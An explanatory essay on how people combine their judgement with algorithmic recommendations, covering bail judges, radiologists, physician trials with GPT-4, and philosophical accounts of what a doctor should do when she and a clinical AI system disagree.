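In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges in an American city who overrode an algorithm's recommendations. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm in those cases, and that most made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

These results may not conflict, because the studies measure different things. Ben-Michael and colleagues point out that the override study measures misconduct among released defendants. That measure leaves out unnecessary bail, on which the PSA did badly in Dane County. An algorithm could do better than judges on one measure and worse on the other. The studies also covered different courts and algorithms.

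If the 10% figure holds up, whether judges should be able to override an algorithm is too broad a question, because a court could leave that power only with the judges who use it well. The court would first need enough past overrides from each judge to separate skill from luck, and it would face the selective labels problem in evaluating each one.

Judges may change a decision because of a recommendation without learning anything from it. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025), describing the study in *Who decides?*, explains that the algorithm's risk predictions had not changed. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the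 judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can presumably point to that recommendation.

Elections seem to have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. Estimates of how much judges rely on the algorithm would therefore depend on how close the election was when the data were collected.

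### Radiologists and a program better than most of them

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether a program that outperforms most of its users can help them. The study involved 227 professional radiologists and chest X-rays from 324 patients. The radiologists always saw the X-ray, and sometimes also saw the program's probability for each condition, the patient's clinical history, or both. The program had only the X-ray. For each condition, the radiologists gave a probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

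The researchers used three designs because each has a weakness. Most participants (159) saw each patient once, so memory of an earlier reading couldn't affect their answers, but this design doesn't show how one radiologist's view of the same patient changes. Another 33 read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. The remaining 35 read 50 patients without the program and then with it. When radiologists saw a patient again without the program's output, their answers did not shift towards the output they had seen earlier, so the two-week gap seems to have kept memory from affecting the results.

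The program was better than 78% of the radiologists at ranking patients with a condition above those without it. An ideal combination of its output and a radiologist's own judgement would have beaten 86% of them. When radiologists saw the program's output, the average gap between their probabilities and the program's shrank by 18%, but their accuracy did not improve on average, and they took about 4% longer. The clinical history, which the program lacked, reduced their average error by 4%.

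The average includes both gains and losses. The program improved radiologists' judgments when it gave a condition a very low probability, and worsened them when it gave an intermediate one. It also improved the judgments of radiologists who had been unsure on their own, and worsened those of radiologists who had been confident that nothing was there.

To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner. A probability can be written as odds, so that 75% becomes 3 to 1, and taking logarithms turns the combination of evidence into addition:

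new log odds = *b* × (evidence from the program) + *d* × (own log odds).

For an ideal reasoner, *b* and *d* are both 1, and she counts as evidence from the program only what it adds to what she already knows. In the model that fitted best, *d* was 0.87 and *b* was 0.26, which means radiologists gave the program's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight. The researchers call this automation neglect.

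The harm comes from radiologists treating the program's output as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Neglect, or giving the program's output too little weight, would not explain the harm on its own. A radiologist who moves in the right direction but not far enough changes her decision only in cases where an ideal reasoner would change it too, so she benefits less than she could but loses nothing.

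Suppose 10% of patients have some condition. A radiologist sees a shadow on a patient's X-ray and puts the probability of disease at 60%, and a program's output is 30%. The program's output reflects the same shadow that she has already counted. For an X-ray with a shadow like that, 30% may well be low, in which case she should lower her estimate. If she instead treats the output as an independent opinion, she will raise her estimate, because 30% is three times the usual rate. Her new estimate will be about 85% if she gives the output full weight, or 68% if she gives it a quarter of the weight.

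Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by how this mistake would change a radiologist's estimate, then looked at how the program's output had actually changed her error. Error is the distance between her probability and the right answer (0 or 1), and it averaged 0.22 across the experiment.

| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Change in average error with the program |
|---|---|---|
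| She moves in the right direction, and not too far | 24.7% | −0.111 |
| She moves in the right direction, perhaps too far | 53.8% | +0.033 |
| She moves in the wrong direction | 21.5% | +0.043 |

Weighted by their shares of the readings, these changes add up to almost exactly zero, because large gains in a quarter of the readings offset smaller losses in the rest.

One reason for caution is that the researchers had not registered this modelling in advance. Their right answers also came from five experienced chest radiologists, since most of these conditions have no definitive test, and the program dates from 2019. Radiologists don't always underweight advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which very experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly, but only 46% when a supposed AI system gave them a wrong rating.

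### Dividing the cases

If people are bad at combining the program's output with their own judgement, it may be better to let the person or the program decide alone. Agarwal and colleagues looked at one common X-ray finding, a cloudy area in the lung, and calculated whether each case should go to the program, to a radiologist, or to a radiologist who sees the program's output. They valued a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and varied the cost of a missed diagnosis.

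When a miss costs less than $100, the program should decide almost every case. When a miss costs far more, radiologists should decide about half of the cases, most of them without seeing the program's output. The division that minimises errors would also save about $5 per patient compared with sending every case to radiologists. If ideal reasoners replaced the radiologists, the program would still decide 21% of cases alone even at $10,000 per miss, but people would use its output in the others. The argument for having radiologists and the program work separately therefore depends on the mistakes these radiologists made, which training might reduce.

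The calculation sorts cases by the program's probability. If the program is confidently wrong about a patient, no radiologist will look at the X-ray. A radiologist who knows she receives only doubtful cases may also read them differently. The researchers leave this second problem to later work.

### Pairs against the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people and AI systems together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the system, but worse than the system alone when the system was better.

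This result compares the pair with the better of the person and the system working alone, so a pair can fail the test even if the advice helped the person a great deal. It therefore doesn't show that AI advice makes decisions worse, though people often cite it as evidence of that. The split between the two kinds of task is also partly arithmetic, since a more accurate system is harder for the pair to beat. People who are good at a task may also be better at spotting the system's errors, but the split alone doesn't prove it.

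Trials of language models with physicians have given mixed results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a randomised trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Some could use GPT-4 and their usual resources, and the others only the usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

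The physicians therefore did not benefit from most of what the model could do on these cases. But the trial randomised access to a chatbot rather than showing physicians its advice. They chose what to ask, and may never have seen the answer the model would have given to the whole case. The low score of the physicians with GPT-4 could reflect stubbornness, poor questions or both.

*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a randomised trial with 92 physicians, found better results. The physicians answered questions about what to do for a patient, which had no single right answer, and were scored using rubrics written by experts. Those with GPT-4 scored over 6 points higher than those without it. One possible reason is that physicians can gain points on an open question by adding good suggestions from a chatbot that they hadn't thought of, without having to give up a diagnosis.

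Both trials used written cases and a model that is now well out of date. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) tested a setting closer to practice, in which a system made suggestions by voice during a simulated consultation. In discussing earlier work, it notes that benefits may be larger when physicians have training in AI or when the system is part of a planned workflow. That would fit the radiology results, in which people had the information but used it badly.

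*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a 2026 trial in real clinics, compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. It found no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, test orders or treatment plans, and a classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart. The researchers took this as evidence that physicians weren't simply copying the chatbot. Any benefit probably didn't come from changes in these decisions, unless the changes were too small or too varied to detect.

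### Should the physician step aside?

In August 2026 the medical journal JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They argue that language models already rival or outperform physicians at taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to grow as models improve and as physicians who rely on them lose skill. Where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, they say, it also beats the combination, so a physician who remains involved to correct errors is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". According to epocrates, a medical reference service, they expect autonomous AI in some clinical workflows by 2030.

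Their claim about combinations has decent support as a description of the average. It is roughly what Vaccaro and colleagues found, and what happened in the GPT-4 diagnosis trial. But it doesn't hold in every case. The chest X-ray program was better than most radiologists, yet an ideal combination of the two would have been better than the program alone. Even the actual radiologists did better than the program on cases where its predictions were uncertain. A hospital that removed radiologists entirely would lose that advantage, which is why Agarwal and colleagues recommend dividing the cases between radiologists and the program.

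The claim that models already outperform physicians has been disputed since before the essay appeared. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers changed multiple-choice questions so that the right answer became "none of the other answers". The reasoning needed was the same, but the accuracy of leading systems fell sharply, in some cases by more than a third. In one study, OpenAI's o1-preview model outperformed physicians on some common clinical reasoning tasks, but an article in the medical journal JMIR concludes that this doesn't justify removing physicians from diagnosis, and calls for prospective trials. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) accepts that on complex reasoning tasks, AI alone can beat physicians who have access to it, but compares these tests to licensing exams, which isolate reasoning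 and leave out much of medical practice.

The objection about missing context has some experimental support, since radiologists improved when they saw the clinical history. But a language model can read a clinical history too, and taking one is among the five tasks in the JAMA essay. The objection is strongest for things nobody has written down, such as how ill a patient looks or what her family will tolerate. In a response reported in eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, argued more broadly that medicine is more than a collection of tasks and needs human judgement and intuition. That may be true, but it doesn't show that a physician's intuition improves the particular decisions in dispute.

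Rare failures are a more serious problem for the essay's argument. If a model makes a disastrous mistake in one case in 1,000, a six-case test has a better than 99% chance of missing it, so high average scores on small sets of cases are almost no evidence about this kind of risk. However, rare failures justify keeping a physician only if she would catch them, and someone who has seen a system get hundreds of cases right may not check carefully. Toro-Tobon also doubts that physicians can reliably catch a system's errors.

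Both camps have an interest in the outcome. Vinod Khosla is a venture capitalist and Neal Khosla runs a health technology company. On the other side, eMarketer cites a survey by Sermo, a physician network, in which 99% of physicians said they should keep final authority. The survey measures what physicians want, but not whether their patients would be better off.

Part of the dispute is about which comparison to make. *Human-AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models* summarises the argument of Rodman and Zwaan (2026), who want to know whether a physician with AI does better than a physician alone. Emanuel and his co-authors want to know whether a physician with AI does better than the AI alone. Rodman and Zwaan's comparison is the useful one if a physician will make the decision anyway, because the law requires it or patients insist. A health service that is free to choose whether a physician decides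 needs both comparisons.

A health service also doesn't have to use one arrangement for all of medicine. The person's role could vary by type of case, depending on how accurate she and the system are and how much their errors overlap. If she is almost never right when the system is wrong, her time is better spent on other work. A second reading is much more useful when the two are about equally accurate but make different mistakes.

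A hospital can find out which of these holds by having physicians and the system judge the same few hundred cases independently, then establishing the right answers. This costs little compared with buying the wrong system and can reveal common errors, but it will almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in 10,000 cases.

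## What to do when the person and the system disagree

A hospital may know from its records how often its doctors are right when they disagree with a program, but a doctor still has to decide what to do for each patient. Philosophers have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which two people who are equally good at judging a question disagree.

### Disagreement between equals

In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), David Christensen imagines two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic working out what each diner owes on a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks each friend should now be much less confident, and that neither has reason to prefer an answer just because it is her own. Philosophers call this the equal weight view.

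Adam Elga defended it in the same year, in *Reflection and Disagreement*, and made it more precise. Before thinking about a question, you can estimate how likely you are to be right if you and a particular adviser disagree about it. Elga's rule is that once you disagree, your confidence in your own answer should equal that earlier estimate. A peer is an adviser who is as likely as you are to be right when you disagree. Elga argues that any other rule would let people conclude that they were better judges than their peers without checking any answers. For example, someone who favored her own answer in every disagreement would come to think she had been right in most of them.

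The main rival to the equal weight view is the total evidence view, which Thomas Kelly defends in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010). Kelly argues that a peer's opinion adds to the evidence both people started with but doesn't cancel it. Suppose a scan clearly shows a harmless cyst, but one of two doctors mistakes it for a tumour. Under the equal weight view, both should move towards the middle, as if the scan supported them equally. Kelly thinks the doctor who read it correctly has more reason to stand firm.

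Kelly may be right about which doctor has the better reasons, but neither doctor can use his view to find out who should give way, because the one who misread the scan also thinks she read it correctly. Christensen argues that you should judge the other person's reliability by something other than the reasoning in dispute. You can still dismiss some opinions on this view. If the friend at the restaurant says that each diner owes $450, which is more than the whole bill, she has obviously made a mistake.

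### Can a system be a peer?

A system can be a peer by Elga's definition, which requires only a record of being right and wrong, even if it has no reasons for its answers. In the imaginary 1,000 cases used earlier, the person and the system disagreed in 220, and the person was right in 60 of them. So before she looks at a case, her chance of being right in a disagreement is 60 out of 220, or 27%. By Elga's rule, she should be 27% confident in her own answer when the system contradicts it, unless something about the case changes the odds. The system here is better than a peer. It would be a peer if each of them were right in 110 of the 220.

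Physicians usually expect more of a peer than a good record. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, apply the equal weight view to doctors and add the condition that peers can exchange reasons. A physician whose colleague disagrees can ask how he weighed the evidence. Either may persuade the other, or they may agree that they need another test. A diagnostic system can't take part in such an exchange. Some tools, such as LIME, estimate which features of a case contributed most to an output, and Kempt and Nagel admit that these features come close to reasons. But the physician has to interpret them using her own assumptions, so she may be reading her own reasoning into the output. Kempt and Nagel conclude that she can't have a peer disagreement with a system.

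In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) are also wary of the word "peer". Philosophers often list intelligence and freedom from bias among the qualities that make someone a peer, and it isn't clear what either would mean for a system.

A doctor can use a system's record to judge how far to lower her confidence when it disagrees with her, but an exchange of reasons helps her find the mistake. If a colleague tells a radiologist that the spot she took for a lung nodule is the patient's nipple, she can look again and settle the matter. When a program gives the spot a low score, she learns only the odds that it is a nodule. So even if Kempt and Nagel are right that the system is not a peer, she can't ignore it, though she lacks the usual way of finding out who is wrong.

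### Which conflicts are disagreements

Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, point out that many conflicts between a physician and a system are just errors on one side. They imagine a physician and a program assessing three patients for breast cancer. With the first patient, the physician makes a mistake. She has copied down the wrong treatment history and plans a first treatment, while the program correctly refers to earlier ones. With the second, the program malfunctions. It misreads the images and reports very late-stage cancer in a woman who feels perfectly well. With the third, the physician sees no cancer and the program indicates an early stage, but she isn't certain and can see how the image might support the program's result.

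They call only the conflict over the last patient a meaningful disagreement. For a disagreement to be meaningful, the physician must be able to find a reasonable assessment of the evidence in the output, and must recognise the limits of her own knowledge. If she can't find such an assessment, they think she no more disagrees with the program than she would with a parrot.

This is more generous to systems than Kempt and Nagel's earlier paper, in which they denied that a physician's interpretation of an output could count as the system's reasons. The classification is easier to apply afterwards, because a malfunction and a meaningful disagreement may look the same when the physician first sees the two answers. But it does give her a first step, which is to check the record and the image for an ordinary error before considering whose judgement is better.

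### Authority and evidence

A doctor can treat a system's output as evidence and combine it with what she knows, or treat it as an authority and adopt it in place of her own conclusion. Pozzi and colleagues take their account of authority from the philosopher Arnon Keren. They quote his 2007 article on testimony, where he writes that an authority's word gives us a "second-order, preemptive reason for disregarding other relevant evidence". For example, a passenger who asks the pilot whether the plane can land safely accepts the answer rather than averaging it with her own impression of the weather.

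People can combine evidence so badly that they would do better to ignore some of it. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study, for example, counted the same shadow twice, once in their own reading and once in the program's output. By the earlier arithmetic, a doctor who can't tell a more accurate system's errors from its successes also does best to treat the system as an authority.

The policy is much less attractive if she has relevant information that the system lacks, because she would have to disregard that information too. Pozzi and colleagues think this is the normal situation in medicine. The exceptions, in their view, are systems whose output can stand alone, such as those that detect diabetic eye disease from images.

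### A small clot and a high risk of bleeding

Pozzi and colleagues developed a case with clinical experts to test the usual answers to disagreement. A 75-year-old arrives at an emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The patient has chronic kidney disease and has previously bled from the gut. A CT scan shows a small clot in a minor artery of the lung.

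Untreated lung clots can kill up to 30% of patients, and the standard treatment is an anticoagulant, or blood thinner. But anticoagulants can cause serious bleeding, and some studies suggest that clots as small as this one don't always need treatment. The evidence is mixed, and the guidelines leave the choice to the physician.

In a hypothetical case, a hospital has a system called PE-TER that recommends treatments for lung clots. Its doctors have used the system for over five years, and it performs about as well as they do. For one patient, PE-TER recommends a full dose of anticoagulant, but Dr. Parker, an experienced physician, would give no drug and monitor the patient closely. The patient is stable and, after bad experiences with anticoagulants, is afraid of bleeding again.

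On the equal weight view, Dr. Parker should be less sure of her plan if PE-TER counts as her peer. But the view doesn't settle what she should do. She can be 50% confident in each of two treatments, but she still has to decide what to give the patient, if anything.

### Deferring to the system

In *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making* (2021), Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch argue that a doctor has a duty to base her judgement on the best knowledge available. If a system is better than doctors at some task, its verdict is the best knowledge available for that task. So when the two disagree, she should, other things being equal, change her judgement to match the system's.

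Bjerring and Busch don't welcome this conclusion. They warn, in the passage that Pozzi and colleagues quote, that a doctor who defers will end up "violating central tenets of patient-centered medicine". They also accept that a doctor's practical know-how may sometimes excuse her from following the system, though she then has to justify the exception.

Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens take a more qualified position in *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare* (2020). They imagine a dermatologist and a system that classify a patient's skin differently, with similar confidence. The dermatologist can't see how the system reached its output, so she doesn't know how much weight to give it. Grote and Berens say that deferring to the system "would seem like a reasonable choice", because it has probably learned from the opinions of several experts. But Kempt and colleagues report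 that Grote and Berens also fear doctors will become reluctant to suggest rarer diseases if a system can contradict them and they can't argue with it.

Training on labels from several experts is a weaker reason to trust the system than it seems, because those experts labelled other patients' images and none of them has examined this patient. If they tended to share a mistake, the system has probably learned it.

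Pozzi and colleagues object that claims about systems outperforming doctors are often inflated, and that a good score doesn't make a system an expert. They add that the score leaves out a doctor's trained intuition and what patients say about their own illness. Inflated claims are a reason to check a system's record, but some systems pass that check. When one does, a doctor who overrides it on intuition needs some evidence that her intuition is reliable in such cases.

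*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026) gives some idea of how often clinicians are right when they overrule a program. Clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images, and their first diagnosis differed from the program's in 499. They switched to the program's answer in 395 of these, and were then right 96% of the time. In the 104 cases where they rejected it, their final diagnosis was right 32% of the time.

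These figures strongly suggest that always deferring would be better, but they don't quite prove it, because with several possible diseases the clinician and the program can both be wrong. The clinicians' final diagnoses were right in 412 of the 499 cases. If they had always deferred, they would have been right in between 379 and 450, depending on how often the program was right in the 71 cases where they rejected its answer and were wrong themselves. Deferring would have produced more correct diagnoses if the program was right in at least 34 of those 71, which seems likely given its record elsewhere. Experience also mattered. From the counts in the study, professors and senior residents were right in 25 of their 56 rejections, and junior residents in only 8 of 48.

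Bjerring and Busch's argument gives Dr. Parker no reason to defer in the lung clot case, because it applies only to systems that are better than doctors, and PE-TER is only about as good. If PE-TER had a clearly better record, the case would be a harder test, but Dr. Parker would still need to know whether that record came from patients like this one.

Pozzi and colleagues explain PE-TER's recommendation by supposing that it compares the patient with others who were stable and generally healthy, and who did best on a full dose. But this patient has kidney disease and a history of bleeding. If PE-TER made that comparison, it used the wrong group of patients, and Dr. Parker may be able to find this out by checking which parts of the medical record it received. The disagreement would then come from a malfunction or a mistake in the data, and in either case she shouldn't defer to the recommendation.

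### Letting the person overrule

Laws and professional guidelines mostly leave the final decision to a person. The EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. The American Medical Association and the World Health Organization recommend something similar for doctors.

One common argument for letting the person reject the system's output comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Somebody must be morally responsible for a serious decision, and a computer can't be. People are responsible only for what they control, and a doctor who can't reject a system's output doesn't control the decision. So she must be able to reject it.

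If the argument works, it shows that doctors should have the power to overrule the system, but not when they should use it. A guideline that Pozzi and colleagues quote lets people overrule predictions "when necessary", which doesn't help Dr. Parker decide. They also complain that overruling is too crude, since she might prefer a compromise, such as a short course of anticoagulant. That seems unfair to the guidelines, because a doctor who is free to reject a recommendation is also free to follow part of it.

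The danger is that people will override the system when they shouldn't. Pozzi and colleagues mention the Smiler rollercoaster at Alton Towers in England, where a person overrode a computerised safety system in 2015 and five people suffered serious injuries. They concede that they have no comparable documented case from medical AI. Such a case would be hard to find, because a patient whose doctor wrongly rejected a warning usually looks like any other patient with a missed diagnosis.

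*Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* (2026), an interview study, found that several cardiologists and patients wanted health professionals to check a system's results and overrule them when necessary. But some of the cardiologists also said they would rely on the system if it confirmed their own view. A doctor who relies on the system only when it agrees with her gets very little from it, because it never changes her decisions.

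Kempt and colleagues try to limit physicians' power to overrule the system without removing it. They think physicians should have a "prerogative to be wrong", because only a physician can take responsibility for the decision. But even a physician who is willing to take the blame must consider any reasonable recommendation and have reasons for rejecting it, just as she would with a colleague's second opinion.

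One worry is that a confident doctor can always find a reason to overrule the program. A hospital could make the requirement stricter by having her write down her reason each time and comparing these reasons with what later happened to the patients. The hospital can test a reason like "The program does badly on blurred scans." "The patient didn't look ill" is harder to test, but a doctor who has been right nine times out of ten when she wrote it deserves some trust. However, overruling the program would then take more paperwork than accepting its answer, which gives tired doctors a motive to accept it.

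### Asking a second physician

Under Kempt and Nagel's "rule of disagreement", the physician makes her own diagnosis before seeing the system's. She can proceed if the two match, but must ask another physician for a second opinion if they differ.

Kempt and Nagel start from what physicians already owe one another. A physician who rejects a colleague's contrary opinion has to justify doing so, which she does by exchanging reasons with him. She can't settle a disagreement with a system this way, because it can't defend its output or respond to her arguments. If she keeps her own diagnosis, she leaves the system's challenge unanswered. If she adopts the system's, nobody can explain the diagnosis. Another physician can give reasons and share responsibility. When the system agrees with her, Kempt and Nagel see no conflict to settle, so its inability to give reasons doesn't matter.

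Kempt and Nagel illustrate this with a physician who asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. He disagrees with her, then dies in an accident before they can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel say we wouldn't allow her simply to adopt his diagnosis, because he can no longer bear responsibility for it. But she could bear that responsibility herself, and given his record, it would be strange to treat his opinion as worthless. The example shows that some living person must answer for the decision, but it's less clear that two people must.

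Another objection is that a certified system with a proven record is as well qualified as a physician, and that medicine already accepts drugs whose workings nobody fully understands. Kempt and Nagel reply that a good general record doesn't explain this particular diagnosis. Following the system's diagnosis would pick an answer without resolving the disagreement. Whether that should matter to a patient depends on how far reliability can replace reasons, which is a separate dispute.

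The rule would add much more work in some settings than in others. In German breast screening, the safety net's alert appeared in only a small share of the examinations read with the program, so asking another doctor each time would take little work. It would take more in the ear study, where the clinician and the program differed in 38% of assessments. Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, think that agreement needs as much justification as disagreement. On that view, the rule would add still more work because it would require a second physician for every patient.

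The benefit of a second physician's opinion depends on whether she finds the same cases hard as the first, which may well happen if they trained in the same department. In the imaginary 1,000 cases, the first physician alone gets 800 right, the system alone gets 900, and they disagree on 220. If the second physician picks the right side in 80% of the disagreements, regardless of which side is right, the total rises to 916. But if the same things mislead both physicians, she might be right in 90% of the 60 disagreements that the first physician got right and only 60% of the 160 that the first physician got wrong. The total would then be 890, which is far better than the first physician alone but worse than following the system, and it would take 220 extra consultations.

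Strictly, the rule doesn't apply to the lung clot case, because it covers conflicting diagnoses and Dr. Parker's diagnosis of a clot matches PE-TER's. Pozzi and colleagues extend the rule to treatment and then raise two objections.

The main objection to consulting a colleague is delay, since treatment for a lung clot has to start quickly. This is serious if the alternative is to follow PE-TER and start the drug at once. It has less force if the alternative is Dr. Parker's own plan, because a patient who is only going to be monitored loses nothing while she talks to a colleague. The delay also depends on the setting, since a colleague may be in the next room in a busy emergency department, but there may be nobody to ask in a small clinic at night. Kempt and Nagel make an exception for places without doctors, where they think the need for some care outweighs the worry about responsibility.

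The other objection is that the second physician may recommend a third treatment, such as a drug that dissolves clots, leaving Dr. Parker with three conflicting recommendations. Kempt and Nagel can reply that the two physicians can discuss it, and that the physician in charge makes the final decision. If two experienced doctors still disagree after talking it through, Dr. Parker has learned that more than one treatment is defensible, and she can tell the patient so. But the second opinion won't have settled the original disagreement, which was its purpose.

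### Looking for the source of the disagreement

Pozzi and colleagues accept that deferring to the system, overruling it or asking a colleague can each be right on occasion, but they object to choosing one in advance. They also deny that every disagreement must be settled in favour of one side, since both may be wrong or each may be partly right. They think the doctor should first ask why she and the system differ.

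Dr. Parker and PE-TER may disagree because they have different evidence. PE-TER might rely mainly on the CT scan, while Dr. Parker can see how ill the patient looks. They may also weigh the same evidence differently, for instance if the patient's history of bleeding counts for less in PE-TER's recommendation. Both recommendations may be cautious but address different risks, since a full dose guards against the clot and monitoring reduces the risk of a bleed. Finally, the recommendations may reflect different values, such as how much a patient's dread of bleeding should count against a small gain in safety.

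The right response depends on the reason for the disagreement. If PE-TER lacks some evidence, Dr. Parker can enter it or allow for its absence. If the dispute is about the size of a risk, she can look for studies of similar patients or order another test, such as an ultrasound of the legs to check for more clots that could travel to the lungs. If the dispute is about values, no accuracy score can settle it, which was also the problem in comparing the PSA with the bail judges.

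*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026) warns that patients can't be expected to choose between two rival authorities when they aren't equipped to assess either. That is a good reason not to ask the patient whether PE-TER or Dr. Parker is right about the chance of a bleed, but the patient can still be asked which outcome they fear more, since they know that best.

Pozzi and colleagues suggest that Dr. Parker might end up giving a short course of anticoagulant, which carries a lower risk of bleeding than the full treatment. A treatment halfway between two others isn't necessarily a good one, even if it looks like a sensible compromise. The invented figures below show serious harms per 100 patients, counting a clot harm and a bleed as equally bad. The two columns of totals differ only in how often the drug causes bleeding.

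| Treatment | Harms from clots | Total harms if a full dose causes 3 bleeds | Total harms if a full dose causes 6 bleeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Full dose | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Short course with half the benefit and half the bleeds | 2 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Short course with three-quarters of the benefit and a third of the bleeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A full dose is better than monitoring if it causes 3 bleeds and worse if it causes 6. A disagreement like the one between PE-TER and Dr. Parker could depend on that number. A short course that halves both the benefit and the bleeding is never the best choice, because its total always falls between the other two. But if it keeps most of the benefit and causes few bleeds, it is the best choice in both cases, and Dr. Parker doesn't need to find out who was right about the bleeding. So before she compromises, she needs medical evidence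 about short courses, not just a wish to give some weight to both sides.

### Does refusing a rule leave the doctor without guidance?

Pozzi and colleagues criticise existing guidelines for failing to say when a doctor should overrule the system. Their own view is open to the same criticism, since they oppose a standard protocol and leave more explicit criteria to future research. *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, which Pozzi and Jongsma wrote after a roundtable in Oxford in May 2025, lists several unanswered questions, including which disagreements doctors need to resolve and whether they should tell patients about them.

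One could reply that medicine is full of decisions without a protocol, and that a list of possible sources is more useful than "when necessary". With the list, Dr. Parker knows to check what information PE-TER had, compare the risks and talk to the patient. Many doctors seem inclined to work this way already. In *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* (2026), cardiologists most often said they would order further investigations if a system contradicted them about coronary artery disease. Others said they would consult a colleague or review the patient's records, and a few would do nothing. These are only survey answers, and some of the extra tests might waste money. Still, the answers suggest that doctors don't see deferring and overruling as their only options.

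The more serious difficulty is that the disagreement may originate inside a system that doctors can't inspect. Dr. Parker can explain how she weighed the history of bleeding, but she may be unable to tell how much that history affected PE-TER's recommendation. Pozzi and colleagues acknowledge that finding the source of a disagreement gets harder as a system uses more kinds of evidence.

Dr. Parker can get some idea of how much the history of bleeding influenced the recommendation by running the case again without it. If the recommendation stays the same, the history probably had little influence, and she has a good reason to discount the advice for this patient. Kempt and Nagel warn that doctors could keep changing a system's settings until it gives the answer they wanted. She can guard against this by deciding beforehand what she will change and what each result would mean.

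Developers could also make the source easier to find. In *Computer Says*, an editorial in the August 2026 issue of the journal that published the lung clot case, Starke, Drogt and Jongsma suggest that a system display its uncertainty and warn doctors when a recommendation lacks information that only the patient can give. PE-TER could show a note that it has no record of the patient's views on the risk of bleeding. Jongsma co-wrote both pieces, so the editorial develops the case-by-case view and isn't independent support for it. The editorial also notes that too much caution can mislead. If the warning appears for every patient, doctors will soon stop reading it.

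Even with better displays, Dr. Parker may check the record, examine the patient and call a colleague, and still not know why PE-TER recommends a full dose. She still has to decide, and the case-by-case view doesn't cover what to do then. A hospital could choose a fallback in advance for each kind of decision. For ear images, it might be the program's answer, at least for junior doctors. When the evidence can't show which of two risks is worse, it might be the patient's preference. Doctors would still be free to depart from the fallback, and the hospital could check whether patients did better in those cases.

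## What agreement between the person and the system shows

The rule of disagreement lets a physician go ahead when the system's diagnosis matches her own, because Kempt and Nagel think she then has no reason to suspect a mistake. But a physician and a system can make the same mistake, and the more often they do, the less their agreement is worth.

### Overlapping errors

In the 1,000 imaginary cases used earlier, the person is right in 800 and the system in 900. They agree in 780 cases and are both wrong in 40 of these, so when they agree, they are right 94.9% of the time. That figure would change if they shared more or fewer errors, even if each still made the same number.

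If their errors were independent, the person would be wrong in a fifth of the 100 cases the system gets wrong, just as she is wrong in a fifth of all cases, so they would share 20 errors. At the other extreme, she makes every mistake the system makes and 100 more of her own. The last row of the table describes someone who copies the system, which raises her accuracy to 90%.

| | Both wrong | Agreements | Shared answer right | Disagreements | System wrong in a disagreement |
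|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 20 | 740 | 97.3% | 260 | 80 (31%) |
| The earlier example | 40 | 780 | 94.9% | 220 | 60 (27%) |
| Complete overlap | 100 | 900 | 88.9% | 100 | 0 |
| Person copies the system | 100 | 1,000 | 90.0% | 0 | none to count |

In the first three rows, agreement becomes more common as it becomes less informative. With these accuracies, doctors who agree with the program in 90% of cases never correct it, though a hospital might be more pleased with that figure than with 74%. All the program's mistakes are in the cases where the doctors agree with it, so their agreement is slight evidence that it is wrong.

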